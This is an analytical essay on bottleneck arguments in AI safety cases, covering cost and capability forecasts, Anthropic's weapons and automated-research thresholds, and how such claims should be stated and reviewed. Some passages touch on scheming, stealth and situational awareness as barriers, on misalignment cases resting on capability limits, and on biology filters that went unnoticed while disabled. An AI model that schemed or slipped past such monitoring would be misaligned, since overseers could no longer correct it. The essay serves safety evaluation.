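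The 80% figure is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which is the production function with σ equal to 1. If labour and research compute both doubled, progress would double, and compute would account for 45% of the gain. After allowing for growth in research compute, he estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%.

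Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month before METR's assessment, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It adds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Google's finding and METR's can both be true, since the companies may use AI differently and measured different things.

Google's finding fits several explanations equally well. A shortage of compute for experiments, or a few tasks that only people can do, could keep faster coding from speeding up the whole process. AI's help with the automated components may also have been too small to show.

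The finding at Anthropic cannot test the software-only claim either, because Anthropic's compute was not fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. Even if compute had stayed constant, a doubling of speed would be possible at any σ of 0.5 or more with equal weights. Ten times the labour would make research 2.8 times as fast at a σ of 5/6 and 3.2 times as fast at a σ of 1, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The predictions differ greatly only after far more AI labour has gone into research, and by then an explosion could be well under way.

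Randomised trials could provide an earlier answer, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run them. Researchers could give many teams the same AI research problem and randomly vary how much AI labour and how much compute each team gets. If teams with 100 times the AI labour but the same compute got only slightly further, that would support the sceptics. But such a trial would have to be tiny compared with the research at a leading company, and the two sides already disagree about how much small experiments can reveal about large ones.

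## How do bottlenecks erode, and can the date be forecast?

Bottlenecks weaken over time, so an argument that holds when a developer releases a model may fail while people are still using it. This erosion can happen in five ways:

- The model learns to do the step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, but later in 2026 GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run.
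- The step gets cheaper. Training a language model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*.
- A written guide or kit replaces skill. In October 2025 Karpathy published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from start to finish. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that four hours on rented chips, at a cost of about $100, produce a model that can hold a conversation. The user no longer has to know how to write the training code.
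- A service sells the step. In the experiment that OpenAI announced in February 2026, GPT-5 could test its mixtures because Ginkgo Bioworks runs experiments for customers.
- A new route avoids the step. In 2019 researchers built DistilBERT by training it on the outputs of a larger model, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

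A new route raises P(not N), the chance that the step is unnecessary, while the other kinds of erosion raise P(B), the chance that someone or something performs the step.

One kind of erosion can also speed up another. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the company Prime Intellect set 18 AI models a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The scores imply that after 24 hours, GPT-5.5 had closed about 8% of the gap between the starting code and the human record, GPT-5.6 Sol about 19%, and Claude Fable 5 about 41%. Fable 5 reached 82% after almost nine days. As models learn this kind of work, they can help make training cheaper for everyone.

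Falling costs are the easiest kind of erosion to forecast because people can measure them every year. New routes are much harder to forecast. For example, someone who tracked only the cost of diffusion plants would not have foreseen centrifuges.

### How long until the budget covers the cost?

Suppose a step costs G times what a project can spend. Each year the cost falls by a factor g and the budget grows by a factor b, so after t years the remaining gap is G/(gb)^t. The project can afford the step when the gap reaches 1, which happens after

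t = ln G / (ln g + ln b) years.

If G is 1,000, g is 6 and b is 2, the gap closes in 6.9/(1.8 + 0.7), or about 2.8 years. If the cost falls only threefold a year and the budget stays the same, it closes in about 6.3 years.

Errors in the rates matter more than errors in the gap. In the faster forecast, raising G tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, adds about 0.9 years, while only halving g, from 6 to 3, adds about 1.1 years.

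The gap and the rates also have to use the same unit. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a step needs, while better chips reduce the price of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives rough rates of 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.3-fold for chips. Together, these cut the step's cost in dollars about 3.9-fold a year, which shortens the 6.3-year forecast to 5.1 years.

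How fast a budget grows depends on whose it is. A lone user's savings may not grow at all. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, partly because chips have improved.

### Where the sixfold figure comes from

The value g = 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of capability was falling. That rate is hard to measure over several years because models soon get nearly full marks on most tests.

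They therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. They gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, choosing the numbers that best fitted the real scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a more capable model should score higher.

The next task was to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. Ho and colleagues used the equation

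capability = k × ln(training compute) + q,

where q stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share the same training methods, so differences in their capability show what compute adds. The average k was 0.168.

Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of compute can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year without changing capability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the same capability needs about a sixth of the compute it needed a year earlier.

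This figure is very uncertain because k differed between the three families. Taken separately, the families imply yearly gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times, with a full range of 1 to 50. At those extremes, the 2.8-year forecast becomes 10 years or 1.5 years.

The method also relies on estimates of how much compute each model used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates have typically been too high. The rate doesn't change if they were always too high by the same factor, but if that factor has grown over time, the true gain is faster than sixfold.

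Ho and colleagues left out models trained on a stronger model's outputs, although such training is one of the least compute-intensive ways to catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, included all kinds of training. For each level of capability, it tracked the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results for different levels were combined. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

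A bottleneck forecast usually needs a catch-up rate of this kind to estimate when others can afford a dangerous capability that one developer has already built. But MIRI's rate comes from few models, and developers may have trained some of them to do well on the tests. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that published estimates of software progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

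### Why small budgets may gain less

The sixfold estimate assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small models with older and newer methods. The most important change was from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The saving from this change grew with the size of the training run. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

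Most of the other improvements saved less than twofold each. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments to estimate the total gain between 2012 and 2023:

| Size of training run | Total gain from better algorithms | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁶ operations | About 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| About 10²² operations | About 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

At an improvement of 1.3-fold a year, closing a 1,000-fold gap on a fixed budget would take about 26 years, or about 13 if chips also improved 1.3-fold a year.

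The figure for large runs is less certain because it is an extrapolation over several powers of ten from models with no more than about 30 million parameters. The experiments also did not cover better data or later stages of training.

If they are right, a capability that now takes a large training run will get cheaper quickly at first and then more slowly as its cost approaches a small budget. Suppose the cost starts at 1,000 times the budget, falls sixfold a year until it is 100 times the budget, and then falls 1.6-fold a year. It would take about 11 years to reach the budget, compared with 3.9 years at a steady sixfold rate.

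*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm gives no benefit until a project has enough compute to exploit it. A small project could still avoid the problem by downloading a finished model or training its own on a stronger model's answers.

### Checking the forecast against GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, gives a rare chance to check such forecasts because people have kept trying to match it for less money. The 2024 figure comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of the researchers behind the scaling experiments.

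| Date | Cost of matching GPT-2 | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | About $43,000 | OpenAI's original run, with 32 Google chips for a week |
| July 2024 | $672 | A replication by Karpathy |
| October 2025 | About $290 | 12 hours on eight rented H100 chips |
| January 2026 | $73 | 3 hours on eight rented H100 chips |

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year on average. A forecaster who applied the sixfold annual rate in 2019 would have expected the cost to reach $73 after about 3.6 years, roughly half the time it took. Including the falling price of compute would have made the predicted date even earlier and the error larger.

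Extrapolating from the series' own past would have led to the opposite mistake. The cost fell about 2.2-fold a year between February 2019 and July 2024. At that rate, it would have reached $73 in mid-2027, about 16 months later than it did. The decline was uneven, with a fourfold drop between October 2025 and January 2026.

Better algorithms explain only part of the decline. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that between 2019 and 2024, cheaper hardware cut the cost about tenfold, and better data and better ways of using it cut it about threefold. More efficient software accounts for most of the remaining twofold or so. By the post's own account, some of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. It estimates gains from algorithms alone at about 1.6-fold a year for models of this size, which supports the idea that small training runs gain less from them.

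Costs can also rise. The price of renting an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026 (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026), apparently because companies could not get enough newer chips. That would raise the cost of the January run from about $65 to $80. By mid-October one index of actual rentals was back at $2.74, though the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

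The series has other weaknesses as a guide to dangerous capabilities. The replications did not all use the same test for matching GPT-2. Engineers also put a lot of effort into this one target. Karpathy found that settings tuned on smaller models did not always work on larger ones.

The gains extend somewhat beyond GPT-2. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes a model he trained in his evenings, which scored 0.384 on a collection of 22 tests. GPT-2 scored 0.257, and a nanochat model that cost about the same as his scored 0.310.

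Progress can also speed up, which makes dates harder to forecast. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in how fast leading models' capability grew, and the best fit was a near doubling in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because it would have missed the effect of models reasoning at length before answering. METR found a similar speed-up at Anthropic from October 2025.

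These results measure capability rather than cost, so they don't directly give a new value for g. But if ln g + ln b doubled, every closing time would halve, and the 2.8-year forecast would become 1.4 years.

### When one advance weakens two barriers

A developer might respond to this uncertainty by relying on two bottlenecks, so that if one erodes, the other still prevents the harm. The second bottleneck helps less if the same advance can weaken both, which we can call correlated erosion.

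Suppose a harm requires two steps, and each has about a 10% chance of coming within reach in the next two years. If the chances are independent, there is about a 1% chance that both steps come within reach. But suppose instead that they depend on whether AI makes a large general advance. With invented figures:

| | Chance of this case | Chance that a given barrier falls | Chance that both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
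| Large general advance | 8% | 90% | 81% |
| No such advance | 92% | 3% | 0.09% |
| Overall | 100% | About 10% | About 6.6% |

Each barrier looks as strong as before, but the chance of losing both is more than six times as high. If one barrier falls, the other has a 66% chance of falling too.

A second barrier may also add little time. If two steps cost 100 and 1,000 times a fixed budget, and both costs fall by a factor of six each year, the first step becomes affordable after 2.6 years and the second after 3.9. The second step delays the harm by only 1.3 years, even though it starts out ten times as expensive.

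Ho and colleagues' results suggest that advances in AI are often general. They gave each model a single capability number, which predicted its scores on very different tests. For tests with more than 25 results, this number explained about 71% of the variation in scores on average. But some Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

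This matters for safety cases like Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which relies on two bottlenecks, stealth and situational awareness. Both are abilities of the same model, so better general reasoning could improve both. A model's lack of knowledge and a laboratory's checks on its customers are probably less closely linked, since a smarter model does not by itself make the laboratory less careful. Ho and colleagues' tests mostly covered mathematics and reasoning, so they give little evidence about whether barriers to physical work weaken at the same time.

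### Barriers that lasted longer than predicted

People were predicting the end of the skill barrier in biology long before today's AI models. In the 2000s and 2010s, synthetic biologists aimed to make living things easier to engineer, and some observers expected this to bring "de-skilling", a decline in the expertise the work requires. *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (Tucker, 2011) described the resulting dispute. Some scholars thought de-skilling would gradually let less expert people build viruses from synthetic DNA. Sceptics replied that the work needed several kinds of expertise and years of practice.

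Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, examined the fear that de-skilling, online genetic sequences and cheaper DNA would open biology to people who wanted to misuse it. They concluded that public debate often presented speculation about the future as if it were already true or soon would be. They thought people paid too much attention to materials and digital information, and too little to tacit knowledge and the institutions where scientists work.

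In a workshop report the same year, Jefferson and colleagues objected to the idea that de-skilling meant any layperson could do the work outside a professional institution. They also pointed out that the more strongly people claimed synthetic biology had turned biology into engineering, the more dangerous the field seemed.

Active Site's 2025 trial is a rough test of the strongest predictions. More than ten years after this debate, few of its novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI, so any claim that almost anyone would soon do such work was wrong.

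The skill bottleneck may have partly eroded. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has weakened some aspects of tacit knowledge, but that people still underestimate the remaining difficulties in weapons programmes. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, a forum post, argues that the skill gap among amateurs may be narrower than people assume, and that three commonly cited barriers to misuse are eroding at the same time.

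Cloud laboratories have also opened up to small customers more slowly than people expected in 2019.

Predictions like these can fail because one part of a step gets cheaper while another stays the same. Suppose a step costs $100,000, of which $90,000 is for materials and $10,000 is for skilled labour. The cost of materials falls threefold every year, but the cost of labour doesn't change. A forecaster who applied the threefold rate to the whole cost would predict that a project with $1,000 could afford the step after 4.2 years. But the step would still cost about $11,000 after four years, and the cost would never fall below $10,000 unless something also replaced the skilled labour. AI advice, which improved between 2025 and 2026, might replace it, but a forecaster couldn't predict when from the price of materials.

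## How do AI developers use bottleneck claims, and what should such a claim state?

AI developers often set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and then argue that a model falls short of it. This is a bottleneck argument if the threshold is defined by one scarce thing that the harm requires, though developers rarely use that term.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it sets out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risk:

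- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it could stand in for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing them.

Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether its recent models have reached CB-1, so it treats them as if they have. It filters dangerous requests, vets the users it exempts from the filters, pays people to report ways to bypass the filters, and guards against theft of the model. It therefore no longer relies on the model being unable to help with known weapons, though it still does so to some extent for novel weapons.

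### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

The threshold for novel weapons has changed several times. In March 2025 it covered substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the threat as moderately resourced groups, perhaps with expert backing, causing damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet give such groups meaningful help with novel weapons.

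According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since 26 May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to complete a whole project, from design to use, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

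Anthropic explains these terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes. A "small number" of specialists could mean hundreds, for example. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline excludes help from newer models.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". In a system card, the safety document it publishes with each model, it called the new wording a clarification of what it had always meant. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces the passage, in which Anthropic also said that its past arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would work for the new one.

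That is probably true, because a model that cannot significantly help a team cannot replace its leading specialist either. But a model that cannot replace the specialist may still help significantly. In an invented example, a team has a 1% chance of success by itself, 4% with an AI model and 30% with a world-leading specialist. The model makes success four times as likely, which is significant help, but it is far from replacing the specialist. If twenty such teams tried independently, the model would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 18% to 56%.

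In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, so Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

The new definition is stricter in one respect. It covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, whereas the February report described damage far beyond that.

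Developers have good reason to define the threshold by expertise. "Significant help" is vague, and a model could save a team a lot of time on reading and planning without removing the project's bottleneck. If a lack of top specialists stops these projects, a developer should watch for a model that can replace those specialists.

The objection is that there may be other routes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the loss of this barrier a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests may miss a related risk, from general improvements that make biological research more productive. A team that can try many more ideas might succeed without anyone of world-leading ability. For the earlier bound on the probability of harm, the new wording makes it easier to test whether the step gets done but does not show that the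 step is necessary.

### The finding for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives the company's reasons for deciding that this model does not cross CB-2 either. Some of the evidence suggests that expertise is becoming less of a bottleneck.

In one exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team had a biologist and help from experts in using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. All the teams used the model, so the exercise does not show how large the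 gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it.

On an automated test of predicting and designing biological sequences, Mythos 5.1 also had better average scores than at least three quarters of 57 people at the leading edge of the field. Anthropic considers this kind of skill necessary but not sufficient for novel design.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert rated it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

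Anthropic identified four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely has new ideas, and tends to settle on the same design however people prompt it.
- It has poor strategic judgement. It accepts the user's framing, makes overly optimistic plans and misses how errors build up over a long project.
- It sometimes misreports what published studies found, in ways that only someone who knows the field would notice.
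- It gives estimates with too much confidence and makes plans that ignore limits it has been told about, such as available space and staff.

These weaknesses matter for CB-2 because judgement is much of what a leading specialist would contribute. But the experts and other testers generally used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. The tests could therefore make the model look further from the threshold than it is, and Anthropic says this possibility modestly lowers its confidence. Better prompting and supporting software also reduced some errors, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

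All four are weaknesses in the same model's reasoning, so one advance could reduce them all. But they have lasted for some time. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an earlier system card, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was also poor at work requiring new approaches and at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

Anthropic did not rely on its finding alone. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, which go beyond those on its weaker models. It had been even more cautious with Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because several states probably have active weapons programmes that a frontier model could speed up.

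Outside reviewers who assessed the public evidence in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. Their main objection was that the decision depends on the subjective judgements of very few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. For example, only three experts gave chemistry ratings, and one found the model useless while the other two found it about as good as a specialist.

The reviewers also suspected the sequence test understated the model's ability. They estimated the human participants had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1. This matters less for the final decision, because the model did well on that test anyway and Anthropic based its conclusion on other weaknesses.

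Finally, they objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological findings, although METR had tested the model for research automation. Because the evidence is so subjective, a second opinion from people who can see the unpublished material would be more useful than another automated score.

### Warning levels before the threshold

CB-2 covers a whole project, so it is much easier to argue that a model has not crossed the threshold than that it has. Showing that a model has crossed it requires evidence about every stage, and nobody can ethically test the whole process, whereas a developer can show that it hasn't by finding one stage where the model falls short. Evidence that a model is getting close can therefore accumulate without ever being enough to trigger the threshold.

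A proposal from June 2026 would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines but add warning levels between them, each based on how far a particular bottleneck has shrunk. Developers would choose measures they can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. They would commit in advance to the result that triggers each level and the safeguards that follow. Once a level is triggered, the developer would have to justify not adding safeguards.

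For example, a developer might count the serious errors an expert has to correct in a model's plan for a harmless research project. If the average were ten today, the developer might set warning levels at five and two. A fall to four would trigger the first warning even though the model still could not replace the expert.

The proposal does not specify the levels, and choosing them would be difficult. A model might make fewer errors on the test project because its developer had trained it on similar projects. The remaining errors might also be the most serious, so a falling count could exaggerate progress. Warning levels would still have one clear advantage over the present arrangement, in which Anthropic has added safeguards before reaching CB-2 without a published trigger requiring it to.

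Published thresholds help only if developers keep to them. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that looked harmless, thezvi expects that the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to add safeguards when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He thinks companies should honour thresholds even when a crossing doesn't seem to count, because they will be tempted to rationalise when rushing to release a model.

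### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates research and development, and for now it tests only for the automation of AI research. Under the current policy, a model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automation.

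Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, not 18-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI's help does not count if it only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

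In February, before these revisions, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as very low because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate the work. METR reviewed that case in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, wording and coarse response options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

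Of METR's objections, the most important for bottleneck arguments was that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Full automation is therefore not necessary for the harm, so showing that a model is far from it does not rule the harm out. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Anthropic had included neither in its case. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

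In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not met the threshold. It had not seen a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and it found that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It based the second finding mostly on everyday use, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of its automated tests and those tests could no longer show how much ability the models lacked.

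Then in November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed. This is compatible with the September finding, because a model may not have doubled the pace of research yet even though its developer expects it to soon. Anyone who relies on such a claim needs to know whether it describes the present or the coming year.

Claims about misalignment, where an AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend, can also depend on a bottleneck. In October METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic's policy allows early arguments to "rely heavily on capability limitations", but Anthropic expects later ones to need restrictions on what models can do, monitoring,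 and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. If METR is right, Anthropic will need much stronger evidence of this kind as its models improve.

Google DeepMind's case about scheming in Gemini also relied on capabilities the model lacked, but OpenAI did not rely on laboratory access as a barrier when it prepared its biology safeguards.

### What a checkable claim states

Outsiders can check a bottleneck claim only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. The table lists ten things such a claim should state and compares them with Anthropic's published claim that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2.

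| Part | What to state | Anthropic's CB-2 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The outcome, and how severe it must be to count | Novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Actor | Who is trying, and what they can already do | A team that may include people with recent doctorates from top programmes |
| Resource budget | Money, time, compute and outside help | Millions of dollars, with no time limit in the definition |
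| Step | What has to get done, in the same words throughout | Supplying what one of a few hundred leading specialists would supply |
| Routes searched | Who looked for ways to avoid the step, for how long, and what they found | The definition takes expertise to be the main barrier |
| Substitutes | Other people, tools and services that could perform the step | The definition compares the model with recruiting a specialist |
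| Evidence | Tests, who ran them, and how far the result was from the danger level | Expert ratings, planning exercises and automated tests |
| Signs of erosion | Results or events that would trigger a review | Anthropic does not fix in advance which tests will decide |
| Expiry | The last date on which anyone should rely on the claim | No date, but Anthropic publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months |
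| Failure | What the developer will do if the claim stops being true | Apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses |

Anthropic is specific about the harm, the actor and the step, but less so about routes around the step and what would change its mind. Some of this vagueness may be deliberate, because a public list of routes to a novel weapon would be dangerous. A developer can still publish how many people searched for routes and for how long, and let an independent reviewer see the list.

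Anthropic defends its flexibility about tests by pointing out that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. These are good reasons to allow new tests, but a developer could also name a few results that would trigger a review, whatever its newer tests show.

### A worked example

A harmless example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that a craft fair gives a prize for the best handmade bowl. The organisers wonder whether AI advice will let beginners win it, in which case they would need a separate class for them. Their claim, with invented figures, might read:

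> We do not expect a beginner to win next June's prize, which usually takes a score of 80 out of 100. A beginner here means someone with less than ten hours' experience, six weeks to prepare, $300 and any public AI model. To win, a beginner needs a bowl of that standard, whoever or whatever makes it. Two potters spent three days looking for ways to get one, and considered shaping it by hand, using a mould, printing it in clay, hiring a potter and buying a finished bowl. Entrants must film themselves at work, which should stop them from hiring a potter or buying a bowl. In a trial, judges spotted 19 of 20 moulded or printed bowls. In April, 60 beginners made bowls by hand with AI advice, and the best scored 61. We will review this claim if a beginner scores 70 or a clay printer goes on sale for under $300. The claim expires on 30 June. If it fails before then, we will open a beginners' class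 and ask finalists to make a bowl in front of the judges.

If a beginner's chance of making a winning bowl by hand is p, the chance that all 60 in the trial would fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This is 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the trial is good evidence only against success rates above roughly 5%. (In general, if n people all fail, this limit is about 3/n.) If 20 beginners enter, a 5% success rate would produce one winning bowl on average. To justify the claim, the organisers therefore need the gap between 61 and 80 as well as the failures.

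The evidence about moulds and printers is weaker. The judges missed one bowl in 20, but with so few bowls the true miss rate could easily be as high as 20%. A beginner who wanted to win would do better using a mould than practising. The organisers should therefore spend their next day testing the judges rather than more beginners.

Only the 60 failures are evidence of inability. The films and the judges' inspection are safeguards, so the claim holds only while the organisers maintain them.

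### Expiry, review and failure

A safety case can end when a set trigger occurs. Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for example, ends if a model improves more than expected. With an expiry date as well, the claim ends on a known day even if nobody notices that the step has become easier.

Choosing when to test again involves a trade-off. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between a model and a threshold. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, with earlier tests if effective compute grew fourfold, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than improve their tests. It also dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

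A developer can still use a rough forecast of when models will be able to perform a step, as long as the bottleneck claim expires well before the forecast date. If forecasts range from nine months to four years, for example, the claim could reasonably last six months but not two years.

Some events, most clearly the release of a more capable model, should end a claim before its expiry date. Anthropic's September finding was about Mythos 5.1, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* refers to a newer model with its own system card. Under the current policy, Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

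Someone other than the developer should check whether the claim still holds. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that would keep readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. The Next Web reports that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements if they protect confidential information.

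Developers also need to test the safeguards they would rely on if a model gained the missing ability, because those safeguards may not be working. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of flagged messages, so nobody could find the problem by checking that record.

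Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and concluded that similar unknown problems were more likely than it had thought. A developer that plans to rely on filters once a bottleneck fails should therefore test every way of reaching the model while the bottleneck still holds, by sending harmless requests through each one, including those that only staff and contractors use.
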